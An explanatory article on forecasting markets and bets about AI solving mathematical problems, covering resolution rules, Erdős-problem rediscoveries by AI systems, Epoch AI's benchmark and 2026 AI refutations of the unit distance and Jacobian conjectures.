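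The bet doesn't require journal acceptance, so publication delays and publishers' authorship rules don't affect it. But the outcome depends entirely on the opinion of one mathematician, who is a party to the bet. He offered three-to-one odds, which made sense for him only if he put Besiroglu's chance of winning below 25%.

Besiroglu and Litt clarified the terms over the following two months:

- On 21 March, the page added that the AI must do novel research. A paper that could merely pass as research is not enough.
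- On 23 March, it added that the budget is in nominal dollars, with no adjustment for inflation.
- On 17 May, it added that the capability must generally be repeatable, although one exceptional autonomous achievement, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would also suffice.

The May clarification began when a trader asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's reading of his own terms, and the trader asked why the creator of a market was doing that. Litt then replied himself, writing that the bet was about a capability and was a proxy for whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians" in research. In the same comment, he added the exception for the Riemann hypothesis. It covers only an autonomous proof, so it is a poor fit for one that a mathematician steered.

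Another trader asked how the budget applies to failed attempts. Under one reading, the models could make thousands of runs at $100,000 each, as long as more than one produced a good enough paper. Under the other, the expected cost of getting a paper must fit the budget. A reply, apparently from Litt, favoured expected cost, subject to Besiroglu's agreement. If each run costs $100,000 and one in twenty succeeds, the expected cost of a paper is $2 million, twenty times the budget, and the models fail under the second reading.

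Litt said the $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He wasn't sure how he would settle the bet if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, but he said he intended to side with Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. This partly addresses the worry about a judge with a stake in the outcome.

In the Epoch AI interview, he also said that people often assess a problem's difficulty only after seeing the proof, when it may look easy. He said this is dangerous with AI because it leads to moving the goalposts. Anyone judging whether a paper is of *Annals* quality will face that temptation each time.

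Autonomy is harder to judge from a paper than quality is. One trader was wary of betting NO because so much money is available to companies that appear to make large advances, and a company could claim a result was autonomous after giving a lot of human guidance. The repeatability requirement helps because Litt could, at least in principle, choose the topics himself in March 2030 and watch what the models produce, which nobody can do with a one-off proof of a famous conjecture. However, the terms don't provide for such a test or its funding.

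Some traders thought a YES would imply much more than good mathematics. One estimated that the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so AI could match its annual output for $4 million and produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. He guessed that this would be worth more than a year of all human mathematical research, and that AI companies would then automate their own research in the same way. His multiplication is right, but his conclusions hold only if mathematical ability carries over to designing AI systems and people can absorb 4,000 major papers a year. Another trader replied that disproving a conjecture can be enough for an *Annals* paper and might take much less general ability.

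### What Litt has said since

After AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt still thought AI was some way from doing mathematical research. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But he allowed that AI developers might soon remove the obstacles, or might already have done so.

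In the Epoch AI interview of January 2026, he said the open problems that AI had solved were at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He said models were "just not that good" at number theory, the subject of the bet, or at algebraic geometry. He thought the main obstacle was that they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, in mathematics or elsewhere. He expected models to do good research soon after they could handle software projects of that length.

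Weeks later he changed his forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement from February: "I now expect to lose this bet." He said he had misjudged both existing and future models, and that the error had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. A judge's prediction of his own loss four years early is fairly strong evidence that he won't rely on a technicality to avoid it.

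But the statement also describes the bet differently from the market. Litt wrote of papers comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", produced at a cost comparable to that of human experts. The market requires only the quality of *Annals* papers, dozens of which appear each year, and restricts the subject to number theory. If Litt applies his own description, the models have to produce better papers, but perhaps in any field. Traders who read only the market page may have priced a slightly different bet.

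By September 2026, an AI had solved Erdős's unit distance problem, and Litt found the result impressive. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), he nevertheless argues that solving problems is only one part of mathematics, and that models still struggle to build theories and find the right questions. He could be right about this and still lose the bet to Besiroglu, because a paper can get into the *Annals* by solving a hard problem with known techniques.

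### Van Doorn's 129 conjectures

In August 2025, Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn who works on formalization in Lean, opened the Manifold market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* It covers the 129 conjectures that Wikipedia's list of conjectures gave as open problems on 1 August 2025. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so van Doorn fixed the date to keep later edits from changing the market. The names of all 129 appear in the comments.

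The list ranges from three Millennium problems (the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture) to curiosities such as Fortune's conjecture, which concerns a way of generating primes. Navier–Stokes, P versus NP and Yang–Mills are absent, so an AI solving one of those would not affect this market. One success anywhere on the list is enough. If each conjecture had only a 0.2% chance of being solved by an AI in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one success that year would be about 23%. A forecaster should therefore focus more on the easiest conjectures than on the Riemann hypothesis.

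Some entries are also ambiguous. Mathematicians had already proved the Erdős–Faber–Lovász conjecture for all sufficiently large cases. The "Kaplansky conjectures" are several statements, one of which Giles Gardam refuted in 2021. The original rules don't specify whether part of such an entry would count, though the April 2026 copy on Manifold has an added rule that requires all parts or the strongest version. The rules also refer only to a "valid proof", not a disproof, although the title uses the word "solve". This omission matters for the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list, because an AI found a counterexample to it in 2026.

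Van Doorn says a collaboration probably doesn't count unless the AI did an "overwhelming amount of the work (>90%)", though people may rewrite an essentially complete AI proof in more readable prose. This threshold allows small human contributions that the Millennium family forbids, but it doesn't specify how to measure the work. If a mathematician finds the key lemma in a week and a model writes the other 200 pages overnight, the AI did well over 90% of the writing and perhaps half of the thinking. Traders can therefore use the threshold mainly as a sign of how strict van Doorn intends to be.

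He deals more neatly with the dispute over brute force among traders in Barnett's market, because nobody has to decide whether a search contains an insight. SAT solvers count as AI, but translating a problem into a form they can handle, or tinkering with the solvers, counts as human work if humans do it. He will therefore probably exclude problems that only involve such tools. His examples are the empty hexagon problem, about patterns among points in the plane, and the colouring problem for Pythagorean triples, the subject of Heule's 200-terabyte proof. If a language model someday does the translation itself, that will count as the AI's work.

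The market goes by the date a proof is posted rather than the date it is accepted. It has a separate YES/NO answer for each year, and once somebody posts a valid AI proof, all the years after the posting date resolve YES, regardless of when a journal publishes it. A majority of the mathematical community still has to accept the proof, and van Doorn promises to leave the market open long enough for disputes to arise. A year resolves NO a few weeks after it starts if he has found no claim and nobody has posted one in the comments. A proof posted in December 2028 and accepted in 2030 would therefore count as "before 2029", whereas the delay would count against it in many of the other questions.

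A problem that a human solved beforehand doesn't count, making this one of the few early markets to explicitly exclude rediscovery. Van Doorn also states that he will not bet, which matters because a creator with a large position could easily interpret a rule like ">90%" in his own favour.

### The questions against five tests

"Title" in the table marks a condition that comes from the wording of a Metaculus title.

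| Question | Target | Autonomy | Publication | Acceptance | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 17432 | A Millennium problem before July 2025 | "An AI system" (title) | None in the title | None in the title | Metaculus administrators |
| Manifold, by June 2025 | A Millennium problem | AI as "primary solver"; human direction allowed | Two reputable papers, preprints included | Academic acceptance | Creator |
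| Metaculus 28536 | A Millennium problem, undecidability included; asks for the date | "Operating independently" (title) | Peer-reviewed mathematics journal (title) | None in the title | Metaculus administrators |
| Manifold, before 2030, 2035 or 2050 | A Millennium problem | No new mathematical insights from people | Peer-reviewed paper or accepted Clay submission | Only through the journal or Clay | Creator |
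| Manifold, before 2032 (Grothenfla) | A Millennium problem | AI as "principal solver" | Peer-reviewed mathematics journal | General acceptance | Creator |
| Manifold, by 2028 (AJama) | The Riemann hypothesis | Separate answers for human, AI and collaboration | Prestigious mathematics journal | Mathematicians and leading experts | Creator |
| Besiroglu, by March 2030 | Number theory papers of *Annals* quality, at $100,000 each | No detailed mathematical guidance | None | Litt's opinion of the quality | Litt |
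| Manifold, before each year to 2040 (van Doorn) | Any of 129 listed conjectures | Over 90% of the work | Public posting | Majority of the mathematical community | Creator, who does not bet |

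## Autumn 2025 to spring 2026: Erdős problems and proofs already in print

Floris van Doorn's market on 129 conjectures has a rule against problems that humans have already solved. Two months after the market opened, staff at OpenAI showed why it needs that rule.

### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

The episode began one evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems and came across problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he used to search for forgotten solutions to such problems with Google. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions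 to another eleven.

At first, OpenAI's researchers described this accurately. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sellke then posted about ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, next wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied on 17 October that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers he did not know about. Weil deleted his post.

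The Decoder also blames Bubeck, who used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, goes too far when she writes that the model took answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. GPT-5 had given Sawhney the reference, but the people who announced the result did not mention this.

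On Bloom's site, "open" means that Bloom personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. He can't rule out that one exists, because Erdős wrote over 1,000 papers and someone who solves one of his problems may not know that he posed it. The label was often wrong before anyone used AI to check it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of which mathematicians had solved years before. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 more, mostly by finding old papers, according to Scientific American.

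Suppose someone had asked on Manifold in September 2025, "Will an AI solve ten open Erdős problems this year?", and had defined "open" by the status on Bloom's site. All ten problems had been listed as open, and they lost that status because of GPT-5, so the creator could have defended a YES resolution in October. Traders can use a list of open problems to see which problems count, but a listed problem may already have been solved.

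### Seven hundred problems, thirteen useful answers

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by a team led by Google DeepMind (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and published the failures along with the successes. People who post single solutions rarely publish their failures, so the mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, warns against inferring success rates from such posts (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*).

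Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier filtered out those that looked wrong, leaving 212 candidates. Mathematicians graded these for correctness, then searched the literature to check for novelty. Of the 200 that received a clear grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős evidently hadn't intended. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question, or one part of it.

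| What the mathematicians concluded | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part or version | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia found a solution already in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Of the 13 useful answers, four were new, four were rediscoveries that Aletheia had apparently worked out for itself, and five came from the literature, so nine were already known in some form. (The abstract counts five new and eight old, but the classification in the paper gives four and nine, as does Quanta Magazine.) Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

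The solution to Problem 1051 is the cleanest of the new results. The problem concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which aₙ is eventually larger than c^(2ⁿ) for some c above 1. Aletheia proved that the sum of all the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is always irrational for such a sequence. If the sum were a fraction p/q, then the part of it from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards, multiplied by q and by the product a₁a₂…aₙ, would be a positive whole number and so at least 1. That limits how fast this part can shrink as n increases. Together with the growth of the sequence, this bound implies that L² ≥ L³ for a number L greater than 1, which is impossible. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and a member of the team, formalized the proof in Lean.

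Problem 652 needed more help. Aletheia's argument relied on a theorem that it attributed to a 1992 paper, but the team couldn't find any such theorem. They found a similar one from 1998 with different exponents, put in the correct ones, and the argument still worked. Van Doorn's 90% threshold would easily allow this repair, but the strict clause in the Manifold questions on the Millennium problems would not, because it lets humans check only the formatting of the proof.

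Of the 200 graded candidates, 4 (2%) were new answers. The low rate matters less for forecasting because most of these questions need only one success. A company can run a model on every conjecture on a list and ignore the failures, but it is limited by the number of people who can read 200 plausible proofs and check whether the correct ones have already been published.

### Problem 397, from claim to examination question

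Problem 397 was an old exercise whose solution at first appeared to be a breakthrough. The problem concerns C(k), the number of ways to choose k objects from 2k, so C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal a product of others, with no number used twice.

Aletheia answered no, with a formula that gives a different example for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

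C(k) · C(2k−2) · C(8k²−8k+2) = C(k−1) · C(2k) · C(8k²−8k+1).

For k = 3, this becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). The first two factors give 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right, which is 3.96 times as large. C(x) is always 4 − 2/x times C(x−1), so C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and the two sides are equal. The trick is to find a value of x that corrects the imbalance for each k.

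Other people then found a solution independently with two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the startup Harmonic. The problem was 45 years old and on Bloom's list, and anyone could check the identity with a page of algebra. The case that AI had solved an open problem therefore looked very strong until somebody noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one from a selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues mention that a commenter in an online discussion of the test had called it "too easy".

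Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed any of this, since Lean does not track who found an argument first. A search for papers on Erdős's problem would not have found the test either, because its setters had no reason to mention him. Under van Doorn's rule the answer is clearly NO, since humans had already solved the problem. But a question creator who applied the same rule the day after the announcement would have resolved the question YES in good faith.

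### Tao's degrees of contamination

Tao treats contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree. In discussing problem 728, for instance, he distinguished between a solution already in the literature and similar results proved by similar methods. The cases from that winter cover nearly the whole scale.

Early on Christmas morning of 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős and Donald Newman had proved a theorem that settles the problem. Erdős had apparently posed the problem after publishing the answer. The correction came so quickly because Aletheia had already found the paper and the DeepMind team knew about it. "As someone who has fallen for this twice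 now, it's quite gut-wrenching", Barreto wrote in a comment that Quanta Magazine quotes.

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai solved problem 1089 in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Scientific American credits Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues say their human experts found it after Aletheia had produced its own solution. For problem 659, a 2014 blog post contained essentially the right construction but didn't consider one of the cases needed for a full solution. A resolver would have to decide whether that counts as a human having "solved" the problem.

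Problem 281 is harder to classify. In January 2026, Neel Somani used an AI to get a proof based on ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. A user of Bloom's site called KoishiChan then noticed that the result follows immediately from two older theorems, one by Harold Davenport and Erdős from 1936 and one by Claude Ambrose Rogers that appears in print only on three pages of a 1966 book. As far as anyone knew, nobody had combined the two to answer this question, and the AI's argument was quite different. A rule that says only "solved by a human beforehand" doesn't settle whether a problem counts as solved when humans had done all the difficult work but hadn't drawn the conclusion.

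Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, is one of the clearer cases. Barreto and Price solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof. KoishiChan, who had found earlier sources for several other AI solutions, searched for one here and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore calls it the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution known. But the number theorist Carl Pomerance soon released a note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it. Tao also pointed out that the original formulation was faulty and allowed trivial solutions. A sensible version had existed for only a few months, so there had been little time for anyone to publish a solution.

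A second scale describes how the AI reached its solution. It can look one up, half-remember it from training, or work it out without knowing the earlier one. Feng and colleagues tried to tell these apart by reading the logs of Aletheia's reasoning, which record the pages it opened but not what the underlying model learned in training. On problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper but mentioned its sequel many times. The team classified the result as an independent rediscovery, but added that it was very likely "subconscious" plagiarism.

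The team had better evidence that Aletheia had worked independently on problem 935. Their paper, first posted on 29 January 2026, listed Aletheia's solution to part of the problem among the new results. Wouter van Doorn (unconnected with Floris van Doorn's market), a customer service worker and one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site, then told them that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, on the page of a different problem. The team confirmed that Aletheia hadn't opened that page and that the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. On 5 February, they reclassified the result as a rediscovery.

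For most forecasting questions, this second scale shouldn't matter. If the question is whether AI will settle something humans haven't, a rediscovery doesn't count, however the model arrived at it. An independent rediscovery is nearly as good as a new proof when the question is about ability, and excluding it discards evidence. But someone has to show that the rediscovery was independent, and even the people who ran the system often can't.

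Choosing a problem with no published solution also carries a risk, because part of a proof may already be online. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished work for AI systems to attempt within a week. They had tested the questions on language models to check that the answers weren't in the training data. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, had forgotten about a partial proof of the problem he set, which turned up within days in an archived copy of his website.

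### When reciting a proof is enough

By contrast, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* required an AI to write out a proof by the end of 2025, but did not require the AI to have discovered it. If a mathematician had proved the hypothesis and a model had reproduced the proof on request, the market would have resolved YES.

A trader asked whether it would count if he trained a model on the paper and got it to repeat the text word for word. The creator said it would, and he also allowed the model to search the web. Another trader concluded that the question was essentially whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, since getting a model to copy out the proof would then be almost certain. The creator only partly agreed. He thought that a model searching the web soon after the discovery would mostly find pages where the problem was still listed as unsolved,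 and would have to find the proof and recognize that it was correct.

He expected people to take about a year to review a proof before accepting it, but his criteria left its validity to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits two years. If the Institute also had to approve the proof by the end of 2025, only one published by the end of 2023 could have counted. If approval could come later, he might have had to keep the market open for years. The price was 1% on 15 December 2025. This reveals almost nothing about AI, because there was no human proof for an AI to recite and traders had little reason to expect a proof within two weeks. The deadline passed without an accepted proof, so the answer is NO under either reading.

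### Floris van Doorn's two edits

In March 2026, Floris van Doorn added two rules to his market. One requires an AI to prove either all parts of a conjecture or its strongest version.

Three of Aletheia's thirteen useful answers show the rule's purpose. For example, Aletheia correctly answered only the first of the two questions in Problem 1040 and the second of the three in Problem 935. Neither answer would be enough if problems like these were on van Doorn's list.

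The rule works less well for Problem 654. Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with all the points on two perpendicular lines. Because the points lie symmetrically about the crossing, many distances occur twice, and every point has fewer than ¾n different ones. But Erdős had elsewhere posed the question with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line. The counterexample breaks this condition, and Aletheia's separate answer for that version was wrong.

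The version without the extra condition is the stronger conjecture because it covers more sets of points. Proving it would also prove the other version. Refuting it is easier than refuting the other version, but would leave that version open. A rule that requires the strongest version therefore makes proofs harder and disproofs easier, if van Doorn counts disproofs at all.

Under the other rule, if a proof "essentially uses" a human-written article, preprint, blog post or similar text less than three months old, van Doorn may treat it as a collaboration between humans and AI, which would probably not be enough for YES. Citing anything older doesn't count against the AI. The rule covers cases, likely to become common, where a mathematician posts most of an argument and someone has a model finish it the same week.

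Wouter van Doorn's comment on the Erdős site was ten weeks old when the DeepMind team posted its paper. If Aletheia had built its argument on that comment, the rule could have applied, but not if the team had posted the paper four weeks later. A text's age is a crude measure of how much it contributed, and a model that supplies the last lemma to a four-month-old preprint would get full credit. But this rule is easier to apply than the 90% threshold because anyone can check a date, and van Doorn left himself discretion for awkward cases.

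### Leaving the verdict to Epoch AI

Another approach is to let an organization choose the problems and judge the solutions. Epoch AI released a pilot version of such a benchmark in early 2026, partly because the Erdős results were so hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, the pilot includes only problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so a forgotten solution is less likely than on Bloom's site, where many problems had never had a serious attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a later benchmark, applies a similar filter to Bloom's list, using 68 of its 652 open problems, selected for interest and difficulty.

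Open Problems, the pilot's benchmark, also requires that a computer program be able to check a proposed solution. Epoch calls this program a verifier. This requirement suits problems whose answer is an explicit object, such as a graph or a formula with certain properties, but not problems whose answer is a proof written in prose, so the Riemann hypothesis in its usual form wouldn't qualify. The format also favours AI systems, which can propose and test many candidates if they have some way of scoring their attempts.

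Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers by significance. In spring 2026, according to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*, there were four problems in the "moderately interesting" tier, five in "solid result", three in "major advance" and three in "breakthrough". Timothy Johnson's Manifold market, *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, resolves YES if an AI solves a problem in the top tier, "breakthrough", by the end of 2027, before any human does.

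On 29 January 2026, Johnson clarified that breakthrough problems Epoch adds later also count, so traders have to guess how many it will add and how hard they will be. He also said that if people and an AI solve a problem together, he will defer to Epoch on whether the AI gets the credit, and use his own judgment only if Epoch is unclear. Relying on Epoch spares him from interpreting an autonomy clause, but it also means that Epoch can change what his market requires.

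The first solution came from the lowest tier. Barreto and Price, the pair behind problem 728, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other model configurations, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also solved it at least some of the time in Epoch's own tests. This rules out a lucky guess by one model and makes human hints a much less important concern, since Epoch can rerun the attempt under its own conditions. Johnson's market stood at 51% on 19 April 2026. One of the 15 problems had been solved, and it was three tiers below a breakthrough, so traders were evidently counting on rapid progress or on easier problems being added to the list.

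Epoch launched the full version in July 2026, after an AI had settled Erdős's unit distance problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch runs each model four times on each problem, with up to a million output tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If the verifier accepts a solution, Epoch notes this on the problem's page, but it raises the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution. Johnson's rules don't specify which of the two steps settles his market, which would matter if a verifier accepted a solution in the last days of 2027.

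Epoch also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI, the only buyer so far, could learn that it had a solution well before anyone else. A sudden rise in the market price might therefore reflect inside knowledge, though this is mostly a nuisance on a play-money market.

Later in July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, proved a number theory result about the 2-adic absolute Galois group. The problem was in the "solid result" tier, one above the hypergraph problem and two below a breakthrough. On 16 September, Epoch AI changed its policy for problems that humans and AI solve together. Because Johnson defers to Epoch on credit, the standard for his market may also have changed that day, without any edit to its rules. Its price in April may therefore not be directly comparable with a price after September.

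## May to August 2026: AI settles well-known conjectures

Before May 2026, most of the open problems AI had solved were little known outside their specialties. Within the next two months, AI systems refuted two conjectures that many mathematicians know by name. The list for Floris van Doorn's market includes only one of them, and the evidence that the AI worked alone is much better for the other.

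### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about a problem that Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be distance 1 apart, given n points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives almost 2n, since most of its points have four neighbours at distance 1.

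Erdős got more unit distances from the grid by rescaling it. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each grid point that isn't near the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking a large grid of n points until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives nearly 8n unit distances. Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, so choosing a suitable number for each n makes the count grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any ε above 0, the number of unit distances should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

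OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues give a shorter version of the proof, which they checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

The grid corresponds to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Adding a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5, moves any point by exactly distance 1, so such a number works as a unit step. The proof replaces this number system with a sequence of larger ones. In a system of size f, each number has f essentially different images in the complex plane, and the proof uses numbers whose images all have size 1. The number of points and the number of unit steps from each point both grow exponentially with f. The number of steps from each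 point is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the counterexample requires.

The improvement is tiny. For one explicit choice, Alon and colleagues get an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. Even a power this small disproves the conjecture, because the conjecture covers all large n.

The nine mathematicians trace crucial ideas in the proof to earlier work in number theory, and part of the model's argument was more complicated than necessary. But it would be hard to call the proof a rediscovery, because they consider letting f grow without limit to be new and suspect that most experts had believed the conjecture.

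They briefly report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Van Doorn explicitly allows this kind of rewriting. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, the judge of Besiroglu's bet, calling it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself". However, the unit distance conjecture isn't a Millennium problem or one of van Doorn's 129, so the result didn't resolve his market or any of the Millennium questions.

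### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, on 19 July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on X three polynomials that refute the Jacobian conjecture. He had obtained them from Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public only weeks before.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take n numbers and return n numbers, each calculated from the inputs by a polynomial. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y).

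The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number computed at each point from the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. Its size is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume near that point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. Where it is 0, the map flattens space, and no polynomial map can undo it. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes the original. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a non-zero determinant is equivalent to the map being reversible in a small region around each point. The conjecture was therefore that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole.

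Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it would have an inverse if the conjecture were true. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

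Anyone can check this. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the others take a few lines each. The determinant is tedious by hand but easy for a computer algebra program. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formalization in Lean, said a Lean check already existed when he woke up the next morning.

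Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently checked the counterexample in Isabelle. They also proved that the entries in their determinant are the partial derivatives, and they defined what it means for a polynomial map to have a polynomial inverse. These steps address much of the usual concern that a formal statement may not match the theorem.

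They also extended the result to every dimension above three, which is easy because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. There is no similar way to go down a dimension. The conjecture is simple to prove for one variable and remains open for two.

### Why blind search would not have found it

The map is easy to check, but Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. By his count, the determinant of a general map of this degree could have 1,299 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to vanish. The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three degree-seven polynomials in three variables.

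He then explains why it exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. So three inputs give the same output, as the counterexample requires.

The multiplication is still locally reversible because Tao requires the linear polynomial and the quadratic to have no root in common. A small change in the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial. These pairs of polynomials form a curved space, but the conjecture is about ordinary space with three coordinates. A polynomial change of coordinates turns one suitable three-dimensional slice of the curved space into ordinary space. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation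 for it.

Andy Jiang had posted a geometric explanation a day before Tao. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), he found it using AI too.

### What Alpöge and Mathew contributed

Alpöge's own account is a joke in a social media post, where he thanked his "close friend akhil for asking about it" and his "other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reproduces the text. Akhil is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. In the comments Roytburg quotes, Mathew claims no part in finding the map. He says one can check that it is correct but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Alpöge did not answer Roytburg's request for comment.

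According to the post, Mathew raised the problem, and Fable found the answer while Alpöge was busy with the football. The post leaves out what he typed, how many attempts the model made, and whether he told it to look for a counterexample. He might also have suggested the shape of the map.

Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, confirmed the result for *New Scientist* but said he didn't know the prompt. Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku* quotes him as saying that trying everything would not have worked, so there was evidently some insight that nobody had published yet. That insight could have been the model's. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) still cited only the announcement as the source of the map. Van den Essen wrote a well-known book on the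 conjecture and presumably would have cited a paper if there had been one.

### The counterexample under van Doorn's rules

The Jacobian conjecture is on the list of 129, and Alpöge posted the map in July 2026. If the other resolution criteria are met, the question resolves YES for "before 2027" and all later years.

**Does a counterexample count as a "proof"?** A counterexample, together with the calculation that confirms it, is a proof that the conjecture is false. Someone betting on NO could still point to the words "valid proof" in the rules and "has to be proven" in the March 2026 edit, and argue that the conjecture itself must be proven. Van Doorn is unlikely to have meant this, because then no false conjecture on the list, including the Jacobian conjecture, could ever have settled the market, and traders would have had to guess which entries were useless.

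The two-variable case is still open, but the counterexample refutes the strongest version of the conjecture, which is that it holds for every number of variables. That is enough under the March edit, which requires "all parts or the strongest version", even if each number of variables counts as a part.

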